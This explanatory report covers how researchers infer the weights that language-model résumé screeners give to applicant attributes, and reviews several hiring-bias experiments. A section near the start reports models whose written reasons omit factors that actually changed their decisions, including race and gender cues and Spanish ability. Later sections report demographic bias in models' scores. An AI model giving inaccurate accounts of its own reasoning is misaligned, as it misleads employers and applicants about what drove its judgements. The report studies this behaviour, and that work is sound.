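# Inferring how language models weigh job applicants' attributes, and comparing them with recruiters

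## How a screener's weights can be inferred from its scores

Employers use large language models (LLMs), the text-processing systems behind chatbots, to help sort job applications. An employer or a software vendor gives the model a job description, a résumé and written instructions, and the model returns a judgement. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tests six forms of judgement: a decision to shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. Even when a recruiter makes the final decision, the model's output affects which applications the recruiter reads closely.

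*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) warns that a single "AI match score" blurs together estimates of whether a person meets the stated requirements, predictions of whether either side will respond, and recommendations to interview. The wording of the request also affects what a score measures. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used invented profiles from a freelance marketplace and asked a model for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper acknowledges that the model's answer may also include the chance that the freelancer would turn the project down.

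A score of 7 out of 10 gives the candidate and the employer little idea of what produced it. Economists and computer scientists try to work this out by varying applications in controlled ways and recording how the scores change. Their methods apply equally to language models and human recruiters. In this report, a *screener* is any person or system that scores, ranks or selects applicants.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

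Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable way to infer its weights, because the reasons it gives are also generated output and can omit factors that changed the decision.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models the same résumés with different cues to the candidate's race and gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a 10 to 11% higher interview rate for Black and female candidates. Changing the demographic cue flipped the model's decision on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

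Models sometimes mention the factors that shift their decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for factors that affect decisions but don't appear among the stated reasons, and ran it on seven models with 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. For each factor it tested, the program wrote one version of the application that strengthened the factor and one that removed it. A factor counted as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions led to different decisions. Ability in Spanish raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4 percentage points and went largely unmentioned. The other six models cited Spanish often enough for the search to exclude it. An employer therefore cannot tell from a model's explanations alone whether they omit a factor that affects its decisions.

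Language models' reports about their own choices were also only partly accurate in a study outside hiring. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each with four graded attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones, but the attribute that the language model named matched the one that best explained the choice only about 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model, which only estimates how the language model weighed the attributes.

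The most favourable evidence for self-report comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which argues that models can describe quantitatively what drives their decisions. The researchers trained models to choose between options, such as two condos, according to preset attribute weights, and then asked the models what their weights were. They checked the answers against weights estimated from 5,000 of each model's pairwise choices, so even this test of self-report relied on observed behaviour. A model's explanation can suggest which attributes are worth varying, but measuring their weights still requires varying them.

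### Signals: why an attribute can carry weight at all

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives economists' standard account of what a screener does with an application. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and may take a long time to find out after hiring, so hiring is an investment under uncertainty. The employer does see personal data, including education, previous work, race and sex. From past hires, the employer forms beliefs about how productive people with given characteristics tend to be, and offers wages based on those beliefs.

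Spence calls characteristics that applicants can change, such as education, "signals", and fixed ones, such as race and sex, "indices". A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the strong ones less. In his example, *y* units of education cost *y* for a group with a productivity of 1 and *y*/2 for a group with a productivity of 2. Suppose employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and a wage of 1 to everybody else. The less productive group gets no education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive group gets *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions, so the results of hiring confirm employers' belief that education indicates productivity, even though education doesn't raise anyone's productivity in this example.

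The same mechanism can make one qualification mean different things for different people. Spence adds men and women to the model, with the same productivity and costs of education in both groups. Because employers can see sex, they can form separate beliefs about each group, and the two thresholds can differ. Men might need 1.1 units of education to earn the high wage, while women need 1.9. Each belief fits the data it generates, but able women bear higher education costs than equally able men to show the same productivity.

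Later economists often use "signal" more broadly. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) explains that, in the theory of statistical discrimination, group identity itself can serve as a signal of productivity, even for an employer with no preference between groups. In the rival account, taste-based discrimination, the employer does have such a preference. In the broader sense, a signal is any observable feature of an application from which a screener infers something it cannot observe. This sense suits language models because they receive both names and degrees as text.

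The economist Edmund Phelps's 1972 version of the theory shows how a weight can differ between groups. Suppose the employer sees a test result *s*, equal to true productivity plus random noise. With normally distributed productivity and noise, the employer's best guess for a member of a group with average productivity μ is

best guess = (1 − *r*) · μ + *r* · *s*

where *r* is the share of the variation in test results that reflects real differences in productivity. If two groups have the same μ but the test is more reliable for one of them, both groups receive the same guess on average. In the group with the higher *r*, though, a good result helps more and a bad one hurts more.

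Signalling models describe employers who learn from the people they hire. An off-the-shelf language model has usually had no such feedback, and its associations come from its training. Signalling theory explains why a low price or a missing badge might change a score, but it does not show that the language model's inference is correct, or even that the model makes the inference the way an employer would.

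### A weight is an average effect

The method requires only a function *f* that takes an application and a job and returns a score, so researchers don't need to know how the screener works internally. If the same input sometimes produces different scores, they score it several times and take the mean.

In a simple case, Roy and colleagues wrote a backend software engineer's résumé that met every requirement of the job and nothing more. They then removed the evidence for three of the requirements and left the rest unchanged. Over 20 runs, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. The three requirements together were therefore worth 12.5 points in that model's scoring of this résumé for this job.

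Another résumé might lose 5 points or 20. The *implicit weight* of an attribute is the average of such changes:

weight of attribute *k* = average of [ *f*(application with *k*, job) − *f*(same application without *k*, job) ]

The average runs over the other attributes and the jobs in the experiment. It is a causal effect because nothing else in the application differs between the two terms. Its value can change with the applications, jobs and instructions used.

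The weights fitted to a model's scores need not exist as numbers inside the model. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models as general-purpose judges, says that fitted weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation." They can still be stable. When the researchers split each judge's decisions in half and fitted weights to each half, the two sets agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 or higher. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only about 0.61, so weights estimated for one model are a poor guide to another's.

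We can measure an attribute's average effect even if the model does not score applicants by adding up points. Hoffmann and colleagues fit a linear equation to summarise average effects, and state that they do not assume the model is linear. However, an average can hide effects that cancel out. For example, if an attribute adds one point to the scores of half the applications and takes one point from the other half, its implicit weight is zero.

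### Why real résumés mislead

It is hard to infer a model's weights from what its high scorers have in common among real applicants, because applicants' attributes are correlated. For example, people with a master's degree may also have more experience and better-known employers.

A hypothetical screener gives every applicant 5 points, adds 0.3 for each year of experience and ignores degrees. If applicants with a master's degree average eight years of experience and the others average four, the first group will score 1.2 points higher on average. An analyst comparing the two groups would attribute that difference to the degree, although it is due entirely to experience. This is *confounding*, where the effect of one attribute is mistaken for the effect of another because the two vary together.

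Statistical adjustment can help by comparing applicants with the same experience, provided that the records contain enough people who have the degree without the experience and enough who have the experience without the degree. But it accounts only for what the analyst has measured, while a language model reads the whole résumé, including phrasing, layout and detail that no spreadsheet column captures.

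Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher writes the applications and assigns each attribute independently of the others, either at random or by building every combination in equal numbers. Applicants with and without the master's degree then have the same mix of experience, employers and everything else the researcher varies, so the difference between their average scores estimates the effect of the degree. The drawback is that some of the combinations would be rare among real applications.

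Randomisation separates the attributes in a file from one another, but it cannot separate an attribute from what the screener infers from it. When Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to résumés as a cue to race, they acknowledged that a college may also suggest prestige, region or academic focus. The experiment measures the effect of listing a college, but explaining that effect takes further evidence.

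### Reading the regression

Researchers usually estimate all the weights at once with a *regression*, which finds the equation that best fits the scores. Each attribute gets a *coefficient*, the number of points by which the predicted score changes when that attribute changes and the others stay the same. Each coefficient measures a change from the *reference profile*, the candidate used as the baseline for all the others.

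An invented example shows how the coefficients work and how easy they are to misread. A screener scores applicants from two groups, A and B, with and without a required skill. Each of the four combinations of group and skill has the same number of applicants.

| | Has the skill | Lacks the skill | Average | Cost of lacking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 2.4 |

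The two groups have the same average, so an audit that compares only averages would report no gap. Yet lacking the skill costs a member of group B 0.4 points more. With an A applicant who has the skill as the reference profile, the regression is

score = 8.0 − 2.0 · (lacks skill) + 0.2 · (group B) − 0.4 · (lacks skill and group B)

A *main effect* is the effect of one attribute averaged over the others. The main effect of lacking the skill is −2.2, the average of −2.0 and −2.4, and the main effect of belonging to group B is zero. An *interaction effect* is the amount by which one attribute's effect changes when another attribute changes, here −0.4. The coefficient of 0.2 on group B is the gap between the groups among applicants who have the skill, not the average gap across all applicants.

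The zero gap also depends on the share of each group that has the skill. If 80% of each group had it, the same screener would give B an average of 7.72 and A an average of 7.60. If only 20% had it, B's average would be 0.12 points lower than A's. An employer who interviews everyone scoring above 5.9 would interview unskilled applicants from A but reject those from B.

An estimate of 0.4 might be due to chance in which jobs and profiles the experiment used. The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new jobs and profiles. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors gives roughly a 95% interval. If the standard error is 0.1, the interval for the extra penalty runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. If it is 0.3, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, which includes zero, so researchers cannot rule out equal treatment.

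The usual standard error formula treats every score as a separate piece of evidence, which often makes estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose researchers score 500 profiles against each of ten job descriptions, giving 5,000 scores. If one description happens to stress the skill heavily, that affects all 500 of its scores. A *clustered standard error* allows for this by treating the scores for each job as related. Scoring more profiles per job doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only ten jobs.

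### What the weights can answer

The main effects, such as the invented screener's 2.2 points for the skill, show what a screener weights and how heavily. Job descriptions can't replace these measurements, because requirements for the same job can affect the score by different amounts. Roy and colleagues found detectably different effects in 39 of 56 pairings of a job with a model.

Interactions show whether the screener applies the same weight to everybody. In the example, the weight on the skill differs by 0.4 points between groups, which neither the average gap nor the main effect of the skill would have revealed.

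Finding out whether recruiters would weight the skill in the same way requires data from recruiters. Researchers can ask them to rate invented profiles and, to reward honest answers, match them with real candidates based on their ratings. If recruiters also took 2.0 points from A and 2.4 from B, the model would agree with them perfectly, but both would be treating the groups unequally. As Zhao and Wei caution, recruiters disagree among themselves and their judgements may reflect past inequities, so a match shows that the model and recruiters are similar but not whether either is right.

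## Experiments that vary every listed attribute at once

A *full factorial design* is an experiment that uses every combination of the attribute levels the researcher has chosen. Levels are the values an attribute can take, such as one, five or nine years of experience. Three levels of experience and two of education make six profiles, and the screener scores all six.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, used a small design of this kind to test 18 recent models. The hiring part used one vacancy, for an operations manager at a logistics company. All the applicants had eight years of relevant experience, good performance ratings and every essential skill. They differed in five attributes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 profiles: man or woman, Black or White, young or old, citizen of a Western or a non-Western country, and with or without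 an undergraduate degree. Each model scored each profile from 0 to 100, ten times.

Each profile with a degree matches an otherwise identical profile without one, which gives 16 pairs. A model's implicit weight on the degree is the average difference within those pairs.

Chupilkin notes that an additive regression on the five attributes gives exactly these differences, because the pairs balance the other four attributes. Averaged over the 18 models, a degree raised scores in hiring by 2.13 points. Black applicants scored 1.14 points higher than White applicants, and women scored 0.37 higher than men. Older applicants scored 0.38 points lower than younger ones, and citizens of non-Western countries scored 0.20 higher than citizens of Western countries.

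Each of the five estimates uses all 32 profiles, which makes the design efficient. Changing one attribute at a time from a single baseline would use most profiles for only one estimate, and would measure each effect only for candidates who resemble the baseline.

The drawback is that the number of profiles grows quickly with the number of attributes and levels. Ten attributes with two levels each make 1,024 profiles, and ten with four levels make more than a million. Researchers with long lists of attributes therefore draw profiles at random. In an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers randomly assigned experience, education and skills to about 361,000 fictitious résumés and had five models, all now old, score them. Political scientists and marketers call this kind of experiment a conjoint. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, the researcher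 sets the distribution of the attributes in advance. When one attribute's effect depends on another, its average effect depends on how often each combination occurs, so the choice of distribution affects the result. A full factorial design gives every combination equal weight, even those that are rare among real applicants.

### The Malt experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues at the French freelance platform Malt applied a much larger design to one model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the platform was using at the time. The work was full-stack development, meaning programming both the visible part of a website and the server behind it. About 90% of the platform's full-stack developers in France have male first names.

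The researchers built freelancer profiles from ten attributes. Three had three levels each: name (European male, European female or Arabic male), years of experience (1, 5 or 9) and technical skills (an exact match for the job, a close substitute or a distant one). Daily rate had five levels, from €300 to €500, and so did reputation on the platform, from no completed projects to five projects with top ratings and a badge. The other five had two levels each: full-time or part-time, on-site or remote, large or small former employer, background in banking or e-commerce, and bachelor's or master's degree. The researchers left out Arabic female names because they are very rare among the platform's full-stack developers.

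They wrote 16 project briefs in the same way. The recruiter had a male or female first name and worked for a small business or a large corporation. The job was on-site or allowed remote work, and was full-time or three days a week. Every brief offered €400 a day for six months in banking and insurance, and asked for five years of experience and knowledge of the programming tool Node.js.

The levels in this list multiply to 3 · 3 · 3 · 5 · 5 · 2⁵ = 21,600 profiles, but Hoffmann and colleagues report 10,800. Their total of 172,800 profile-brief pairs is 10,800 times 16, so the gap arises before they match profiles with briefs. Their September 2025 workshop version has the same levels and total.

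The discrepancy is a factor of exactly two, which suggests that one two-level attribute did not vary freely or that the published list has an error. If the researchers scored a balanced half of the combinations, the average weights would still be sound, but some interactions would be impossible to tell apart. The paper gives each attribute its own weight, which the regression could not have estimated if two attributes had always varied together. The discrepancy is unlikely to overturn the large effects, but the design may not have been a complete factorial.

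For each pair, the researchers told the model, in French, to act as an expert in matching freelancers with projects on Malt. They asked for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, where 2.5 means 25%, followed by a justification of at most two sentences. They did not ask the model to avoid bias, because they wanted to observe its default behaviour. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They ran every pair three times, for a total of 518,400 requests, and used the mean of the three scores.

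They asked for the justification partly because earlier work had found that written reasoning improves performance on complex evaluations. But the required format puts the score first, and a language model generates text in order, so a justification that follows the score cannot have improved it.

### The equation and the weights

Hoffmann and colleagues fit this equation to the scores (with δ here for the second set of weights, to keep the two apart):

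score*ᵢⱼ* = α + Σ*ₖ* β*ₖ* · x*ᵢₖ* + Σ*ₙ* δ*ₙ* · m*ᵢⱼₙ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

- score*ᵢⱼ* is the mean score of profile *i* for brief *j* over the three runs.
- α is the expected score of the reference profile. This is a European man with a master's degree, a large former employer, a background in the client's industry and a strong reputation on the platform, whose skills, experience, rate and working arrangements all match the brief.
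- x*ᵢₖ* describes the freelancer alone, such as having a bachelor's degree, and β*ₖ* is the change in score that goes with it.
- m*ᵢⱼₙ* describes the fit between freelancer and brief, such as wanting remote work when the job is on-site, and δ*ₙ* is the penalty or bonus for it.
- ε*ᵢⱼ* is whatever the sum fails to reproduce.

The table gives the main estimates. Scores ran from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

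| Difference from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 1 year of experience (5 required) | −2.25 |
| 9 years of experience | +0.07 |
| No history on the platform | −1.19 |
| One completed project | −0.56 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 |
| Close substitute skills | −0.3 |
| Daily rate off target (largest penalty) | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work, job is on-site | −0.50 |
| Prefers part-time work | −0.09 (not significant) |
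| Bachelor's instead of master's degree | −0.06 |
| Small former employer, or another industry | −0.04 to −0.05 each |
| European female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

One of the paper's sample profiles shows how the equation works. Marie has one year of experience, one completed project without a badge, a close substitute for the required skill and a rate of €450, which is €50 over the target. The reference profile scores about 8.4, judging by the percentages that Hoffmann and colleagues attach to some of their effects. If the extra €50 lowers the score by 0.3 points, the low end of the reported range for rates, Marie's predicted score is 8.4 − 2.25 − 0.56 − 0.3 − 0.3, or about 5.0. Her name and master's degree make practically no difference.

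The model penalised daily rates both above and below the client's target. Clients normally prefer to pay less, so the penalty for low rates suggests that the model treated price as a signal of quality. One of its justifications was "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience". But each profile also states the freelancer's experience, and the design gave every level of experience the same mix of rates, so a low rate in these data carries no information about experience. In the real market a low rate may well carry such information, and the same penalty could then be reasonable. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a low rate may also reflect strategy or an urgent need for money.

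A small average weight may not describe the effect on any single applicant. If a model scores applicants in whole or half points, it cannot take 0.06 points off anyone for having a bachelor's degree. An average of that size could mean that a few applicants lost a full point each and the rest lost nothing. If those few are near a cut-off, the loss matters more to them than the average suggests.

### How well a sum of weights describes the model

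The Malt equation reproduced 90% of the variation in scores (*R²* = 0.90). Hoffmann and colleagues also fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up interactions that nobody specified in advance. Its *R²* was 0.93 on the data used to fit it. They conclude that the language model behaves in this setting as if it were adding up weighted attributes.

This seems fair as a rough description, but an R² of 0.90 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Because the design is balanced, we can calculate how much of the variance in scores comes from each attribute. One, five and nine years of experience appear equally often and have effects of −2.25, 0 and +0.07, so experience alone accounts for about 69% of the variance. All the other attributes together account for about 21%. If the researchers had used only five and nine years, and the unexplained variance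 had stayed the same size, R² would have been about 0.7. R² is high largely because the experiment included freelancers with one year of experience for a job that calls for five.

Little of the unexplained 10% is noise. Only 2.48% of pairs received different scores across the three runs, and never by more than one point, so noise can account for at most about 0.3% of the variance. The rest must come from the texts themselves: interactions between attributes, rounding in the model's answers, and average differences between briefs, for which the equation has no term. The equation's typical error is about 0.4 points, more than the penalty for a close substitute skill. The random forest does not establish how much of the unexplained variance comes from interactions, since a forest can be too shallow to find them all.

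An additive equation also described the newer models well, at least for the three attributes that Chupilkin combined (race, gender and degree). The average hiring score was 94.68. White applicants, men and applicants without a degree each scored lower than their counterparts, so the equation subtracts half of each gap from the average to predict the score of a White man without a degree. The predicted score is 92.86, and the actual average for this group was 92.71.

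A good overall fit does not rule out unequal treatment, because an interaction of a few hundredths of a point barely changes R². Hoffmann and colleagues found small differences in the weights between demographic groups. Some language models depart further from a simple sum. *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, a conference paper from August 2026, crossed gender, grades and university prestige and found that high grades helped women much less than men.

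### Different briefs and a second occupation

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether the weights depend on the job by adding interactions between each kind of mismatch and a feature of the brief, such as firm size.

Penalties for too little experience, off-target rates and mismatched working arrangements were larger when the brief came from a large firm. The larger penalty for rates surprised the researchers, since large firms usually have more room in their budgets. When the brief allowed remote work, skills, experience and reputation counted for more, and profiles with female or Arabic names scored slightly lower. When the brief was full-time, penalties for inexperience and mismatched working hours were larger, but penalties over remote work were smaller. The recruiter's gender made no significant difference.

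The experiment shows that the weights changed with the text of the brief, but not why. The researchers suggest that clients of remote workers need stronger guarantees because they cannot supervise them directly. That would be a sensible reason for a client, but a model could have picked up the pattern from its training data without reasoning this way.

They then repeated the experiment for writers of search-engine-optimized (SEO) content. The skills were SEO writing, editorial writing and proofreading, and the industries were e-commerce and tourism. R² was 0.865. Rates above and below the target again lowered scores, though less than for developers, and skills mattered much more. Profiles with female names now scored significantly lower on average, while those with Arabic names scored slightly higher.

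Women are the majority of SEO writers and about a tenth of developers, yet they lost points only as SEO writers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply favours whichever gender is typical for the job. The near-zero weight on female names among developers also did not hold for SEO writers, even though the platform and model were the same and the prompt was almost the same.

### Why the ranking of attributes depends on the levels

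Hoffmann and colleagues rank the attributes by the largest coefficient among each attribute's levels. Experience comes first, then reputation, skills, daily rate and remote work. The ranking compares a four-year gap in experience with a gap between two programming tools, and the researchers chose both gaps. A coefficient three times as large therefore doesn't show that the model gives experience three times as much weight as skills.

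The penalty for low experience would probably have been much smaller if the least experienced freelancers had had four years instead of one, and the penalty for skills might have been the largest if the distant skill had been bookkeeping. The SEO results also suggest that the choice of levels matters, since skills became far more important there and Hoffmann and colleagues say this may partly reflect the skills they selected. Ranking attributes by their largest coefficient also favours those with an extreme level, regardless of the effects of their intermediate levels.

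The measured effect of education can also depend on which levels are compared. The Malt experiment compared a master's degree with a bachelor's and found a difference of 0.06 points out of 10. Chupilkin compared having a degree with having none and found a difference of 2.13 points out of 100, proportionally more than three times as large. The models and jobs differed as well, but even one model scoring one job could easily produce both figures.

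The attributes a researcher holds fixed can also affect the estimated weights. Chupilkin's applicants were so strong that 14% of the hiring scores were exactly 100. A degree cannot raise the score of an applicant already at 100, so the weights might well be larger among weaker applicants.

Comparisons between levels that the experiment used are safer, because they don't depend on how important an attribute such as reputation is in general. At Malt, a first completed project recovered 0.63 of the 1.19 points that a freelancer with no history lost. That is nearly as much as the gain from moving from distant to exactly matching skills.

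### What the standard errors describe

Hoffmann and colleagues cluster their standard errors by brief, which leaves only 16 clusters. With few clusters, the usual formula tends to underestimate the standard errors. A common remedy is to widen the 95% interval, from 1.96 standard errors on either side to 2.13 with 16 clusters. Chupilkin, with 18 clusters, corrected the standard errors themselves and then checked the results with intervals widened in this way.

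None of this matters for a penalty of 2.25 points, but it could for the effects between 0.04 and 0.07 and for the differences between types of brief, each of which is based on comparing eight briefs with eight others.

A harder problem is deciding what uncertainty the standard errors should describe. A standard error normally describes how much the estimate would change if the experiment were repeated, but here the model gives almost the same answer every time, and the design is meant to include every combination of the listed levels. The coefficients are therefore close to exact if they are read as the average differences this model, with this prompt, made between these profiles. On that reading, even the +0.002 for female names is a real but trivial difference, and "not significant" has little meaning.

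Clustering by brief is used to generalize to other briefs, but the 16 briefs here are versions of one vacancy, with the same pay, skills, industry and duration, rather than a sample of Malt's projects. Their spread indicates how much the weights move when four details of that vacancy change. It doesn't show how the weights would differ for a data scientist brief, or for one written in a different style.

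This may also explain why the effect of preferring part-time work in the table, −0.09, is not significant despite being larger than several of the other effects. A mismatch in hours affected scores more for full-time briefs. An effect that is large for half the briefs and small for the other half gets a wide interval when researchers cluster by brief, even if the model would repeat every score exactly. The wide interval would then reflect a real difference in the weights between briefs, not a lack of data.

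Researchers have to sample whatever they want to generalise about. *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* used 385,395 Chinese job advertisements, which supports statements about job advertisements. Chupilkin clusters by model, so the intervals reflect how much effects vary between models, but all the hiring scores come from a single vacancy. Running the same request ten times instead of three would not show how effects vary between models or between vacancies, because it reduces only the noise in a model's answers.

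### A model that is no longer available

The Malt weights describe Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google shut down in its developer service on 1 June 2026 (Google, 2026). Other researchers can reuse the design, but they can no longer rerun the experiment on the same model through that service. Google recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of two replacements, then deprecated it in October. In July, Google also deprecated the temperature setting, which the experiment relied on for stable scores.

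Newer models would probably give different weights. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, preferred the better-qualified version of a résumé after qualifications were added or removed. Larger and newer models did so more often. Weights also differ between models of the same generation. In Chupilkin's hiring experiment, a degree raised the average score in all 18 models, but the effects of age and citizenship were positive in some models and negative in others. The Malt figures are therefore best read as an example of the results the method can produce.

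### Attribution methods and the DeepSeek study

Researchers can also estimate how much each attribute contributes to a score by fitting a flexible statistical model to the scores and dividing each of its predictions among the attributes. *DeepSeek in China*, from the 59th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, uses such "explainable machine learning" techniques alongside linear regression to study DeepSeek, a leading Chinese language model that employers use in recruitment. Women and applicants aged 35 and over received lower predicted scores. The study connects these results with existing inequities in China's labour market.

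Whether a lower predicted score is also a causal effect of age depends on the data, because a flexible model does not remove confounding.

The best-known attribution method uses *Shapley values*, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose that an analyst knows nothing about an applicant and so predicts the average score. The analyst then learns the applicant's attributes one at a time and updates the prediction after each. An attribute's contribution is the change in the prediction when the analyst learns it. That change can depend on what the analyst already knew, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

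φ*ₖ* = average over all orders of [ v(S and *k*) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of attributes that come before *k* in a given order, and v(S) is an applicant's expected score when only those attributes are known. The values for one applicant always add up to the difference between that applicant's predicted score and the average predicted score.

The difficulty is defining "expected" when attributes are correlated. The earlier screener gives 5 points plus 0.3 for each year of experience and ignores degrees. Suppose that half the applicants have a degree and eight years of experience, and the other half have no degree and four years. The average score is 6.8. An applicant with a degree scores 7.4, which leaves 0.6 points to divide between the two attributes.

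In one version of the method, an analyst who first learns that an applicant has a degree predicts 7.4, the average score among people with degrees. Learning the applicant's experience afterwards adds nothing to the prediction. In the opposite order, experience adds the 0.6 points and the degree adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives the degree 0.3 points, although the screener does not use it. In another version, the analyst changes the degree while drawing experience from the whole pool of applicants, and the degree correctly gets zero. But this version needs predictions for people with a degree and four years of experience, and the data include no such people. A statistical model fitted to those data would have to extrapolate. This is one reason why, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, a causal reading of attribution methods often requires extra assumptions. A randomised experiment includes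 these combinations, and the screener itself scores them.

Even with perfectly balanced data, regression weights and Shapley values give different numbers for the same behaviour, because regression weights are measured from the reference profile and Shapley values from the average freelancer. In the Malt experiment, having one year of experience instead of five changed the score by −2.25 points. Assuming the effects are purely additive, the Shapley value of experience is −1.52 for a freelancer with one year, +0.73 for one with five and +0.80 for one with nine. The differences between these values match the regression weights. If only a tenth of the freelancers had one year of experience and the rest had five, the Shapley value for one year would be about −2.03, even if the model scored every freelancer as before.

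## Testing whether an attribute counts differently for different groups

The Malt equation gives each attribute one weight for all freelancers. To find out whether a weight differs between groups, researchers add a *product term*: the attribute multiplied by a variable that equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everybody else. With one kind of mismatch between applicant and job, the equation becomes

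score = α + θ · group + δ · mismatch + λ · (mismatch · group) + ε

The mismatch changes the score by δ for applicants outside the group and by δ + λ for members. The difference between the two weights is therefore λ, and a negative λ means that the mismatch lowers members' scores more. The group term θ is the score gap between members and non-members who are otherwise identical and have no mismatch (the reference profile).

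Hoffmann and colleagues include a product term for every attribute. This gives the same weights as fitting a separate regression for each group and subtracting, because one group's scores then don't affect the other group's weights. For the invented screener from earlier, the equation is 8.0 − 2.0 · (lacks skill) for group A and 8.2 − 2.4 · (lacks skill) for group B. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.2 and −0.4, which are the θ and λ of the joint regression.

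The joint regression is still worth running because it gives a standard error for the difference between the two groups' weights. In the Malt experiment, the model scored both groups against the same briefs, so an unusual brief tends to shift both groups' weights in the same direction, and most of that shift cancels out when one weight is subtracted from the other. The standard errors from two separate regressions don't account for this cancellation.

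When both groups have the same mix of attributes, the average gap between them is

average gap = θ + Σ*ₖ* λ*ₖ* · (share of applicants with mismatch *k*)

The left side can be zero even if the terms on the right are not, because they can cancel. For the invented screener, with half of each group lacking the skill, the terms are 0.2 and −0.4 · 0.5 = −0.2, which sum to zero.

The group term is easy to misread. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had language models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 177 US occupations. They measured weights in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection. For the 20 models with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, being female added 0.119, which raises the odds by about 13%. When they added product terms, the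 coefficient on "female" fell to −0.008. The models still preferred women, but the coefficient now described a woman with zero years of education and experience, and every candidate in the study had at least finished high school.

### What the Malt interactions add up to

Hoffmann and colleagues compared European male names with Arabic male names and with European female names, and master's degrees with bachelor's degrees. The table gives the estimates for Arabic names beside the average weights. Two of those average weights, marked "about", are calculated from the percentages the paper gives for the interactions.

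| Attribute | Average weight | Difference for Arabic male names | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference profile) | | −0.026 | |
| 1 year of experience | −2.25 | +0.071 | 3% smaller |
| Distant skills | −0.69 | +0.019 | 3% smaller |
| Prefers remote work, job is on-site | −0.50 | +0.029 | 6% smaller |
| Daily rate €100 below target | about −0.48 | +0.033 | 7% smaller |
| No history on the platform | −1.19 | −0.068 | 6% larger |
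| Five projects but no badge | about −0.31 | −0.039 | 13% larger |

A freelancer with an Arabic name who matches the brief in every respect scores 0.026 points lower than an otherwise identical European man. If both have only one year of experience, the freelancer with the Arabic name scores 0.045 points higher. If both are experienced but new to the platform, the freelancer with the Arabic name scores 0.094 points lower. The "baseline penalty" that Hoffmann and colleagues report is therefore specific to their reference profile. If they had used a freelancer with one year of experience as the reference, the same data would have shown a baseline advantage.

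For women, the paper mostly reports the direction of each difference, not its size. The baseline gap was close to zero. The model deducted more points from women for experience in another industry and for rates below the target, and fewer for inexperience, a bachelor's degree or a rate above the target.

Freelancers with a bachelor's degree started nearly 0.10 points lower, but inexperience and remote work counted against them less (+0.066 and +0.043), while close and distant skills counted against them slightly more (−0.016 and −0.014). The degree's effect also depended on the freelancer's name. Bachelor's holders with Arabic names lost a further 0.011 points, while women with a bachelor's gained 0.014.

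Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that "penalties are more severe for minority candidates when combined with weaker signals", and give lower reputation and partial skill match as examples. The estimates support the first example for Arabic names. They don't support the second, since the model penalised distant skills less when the name was Arabic, and the harsher skill penalties with published figures are for bachelor's holders. Inexperience is the weakest signal in the experiment, and the model penalised it less in all three comparisons. The estimates show that the weights differ between groups, but in both directions.

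The interactions are also small. The largest, 0.071, is about a twentieth of a standard deviation of the scores. For Arabic names, every penalty in the table keeps its sign and changes by at most 13%, so the paper's phrase "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" seems too strong. But the model's average weights on a master's degree, a large former employer and a background in the client's industry were only 0.04 to 0.06. An Arabic-named newcomer to the platform loses more from the interaction than most freelancers would gain from any one of those attributes.

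### Credentials that help one group more

In the Chinese study, *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, high grades helped women less than men (interaction β = −0.113), as did a degree from an elite university (β = −0.066). Under simulated time pressure, the grade interaction became more negative by a further 0.045. High-achieving women had 35% lower odds of selection than high-achieving men.

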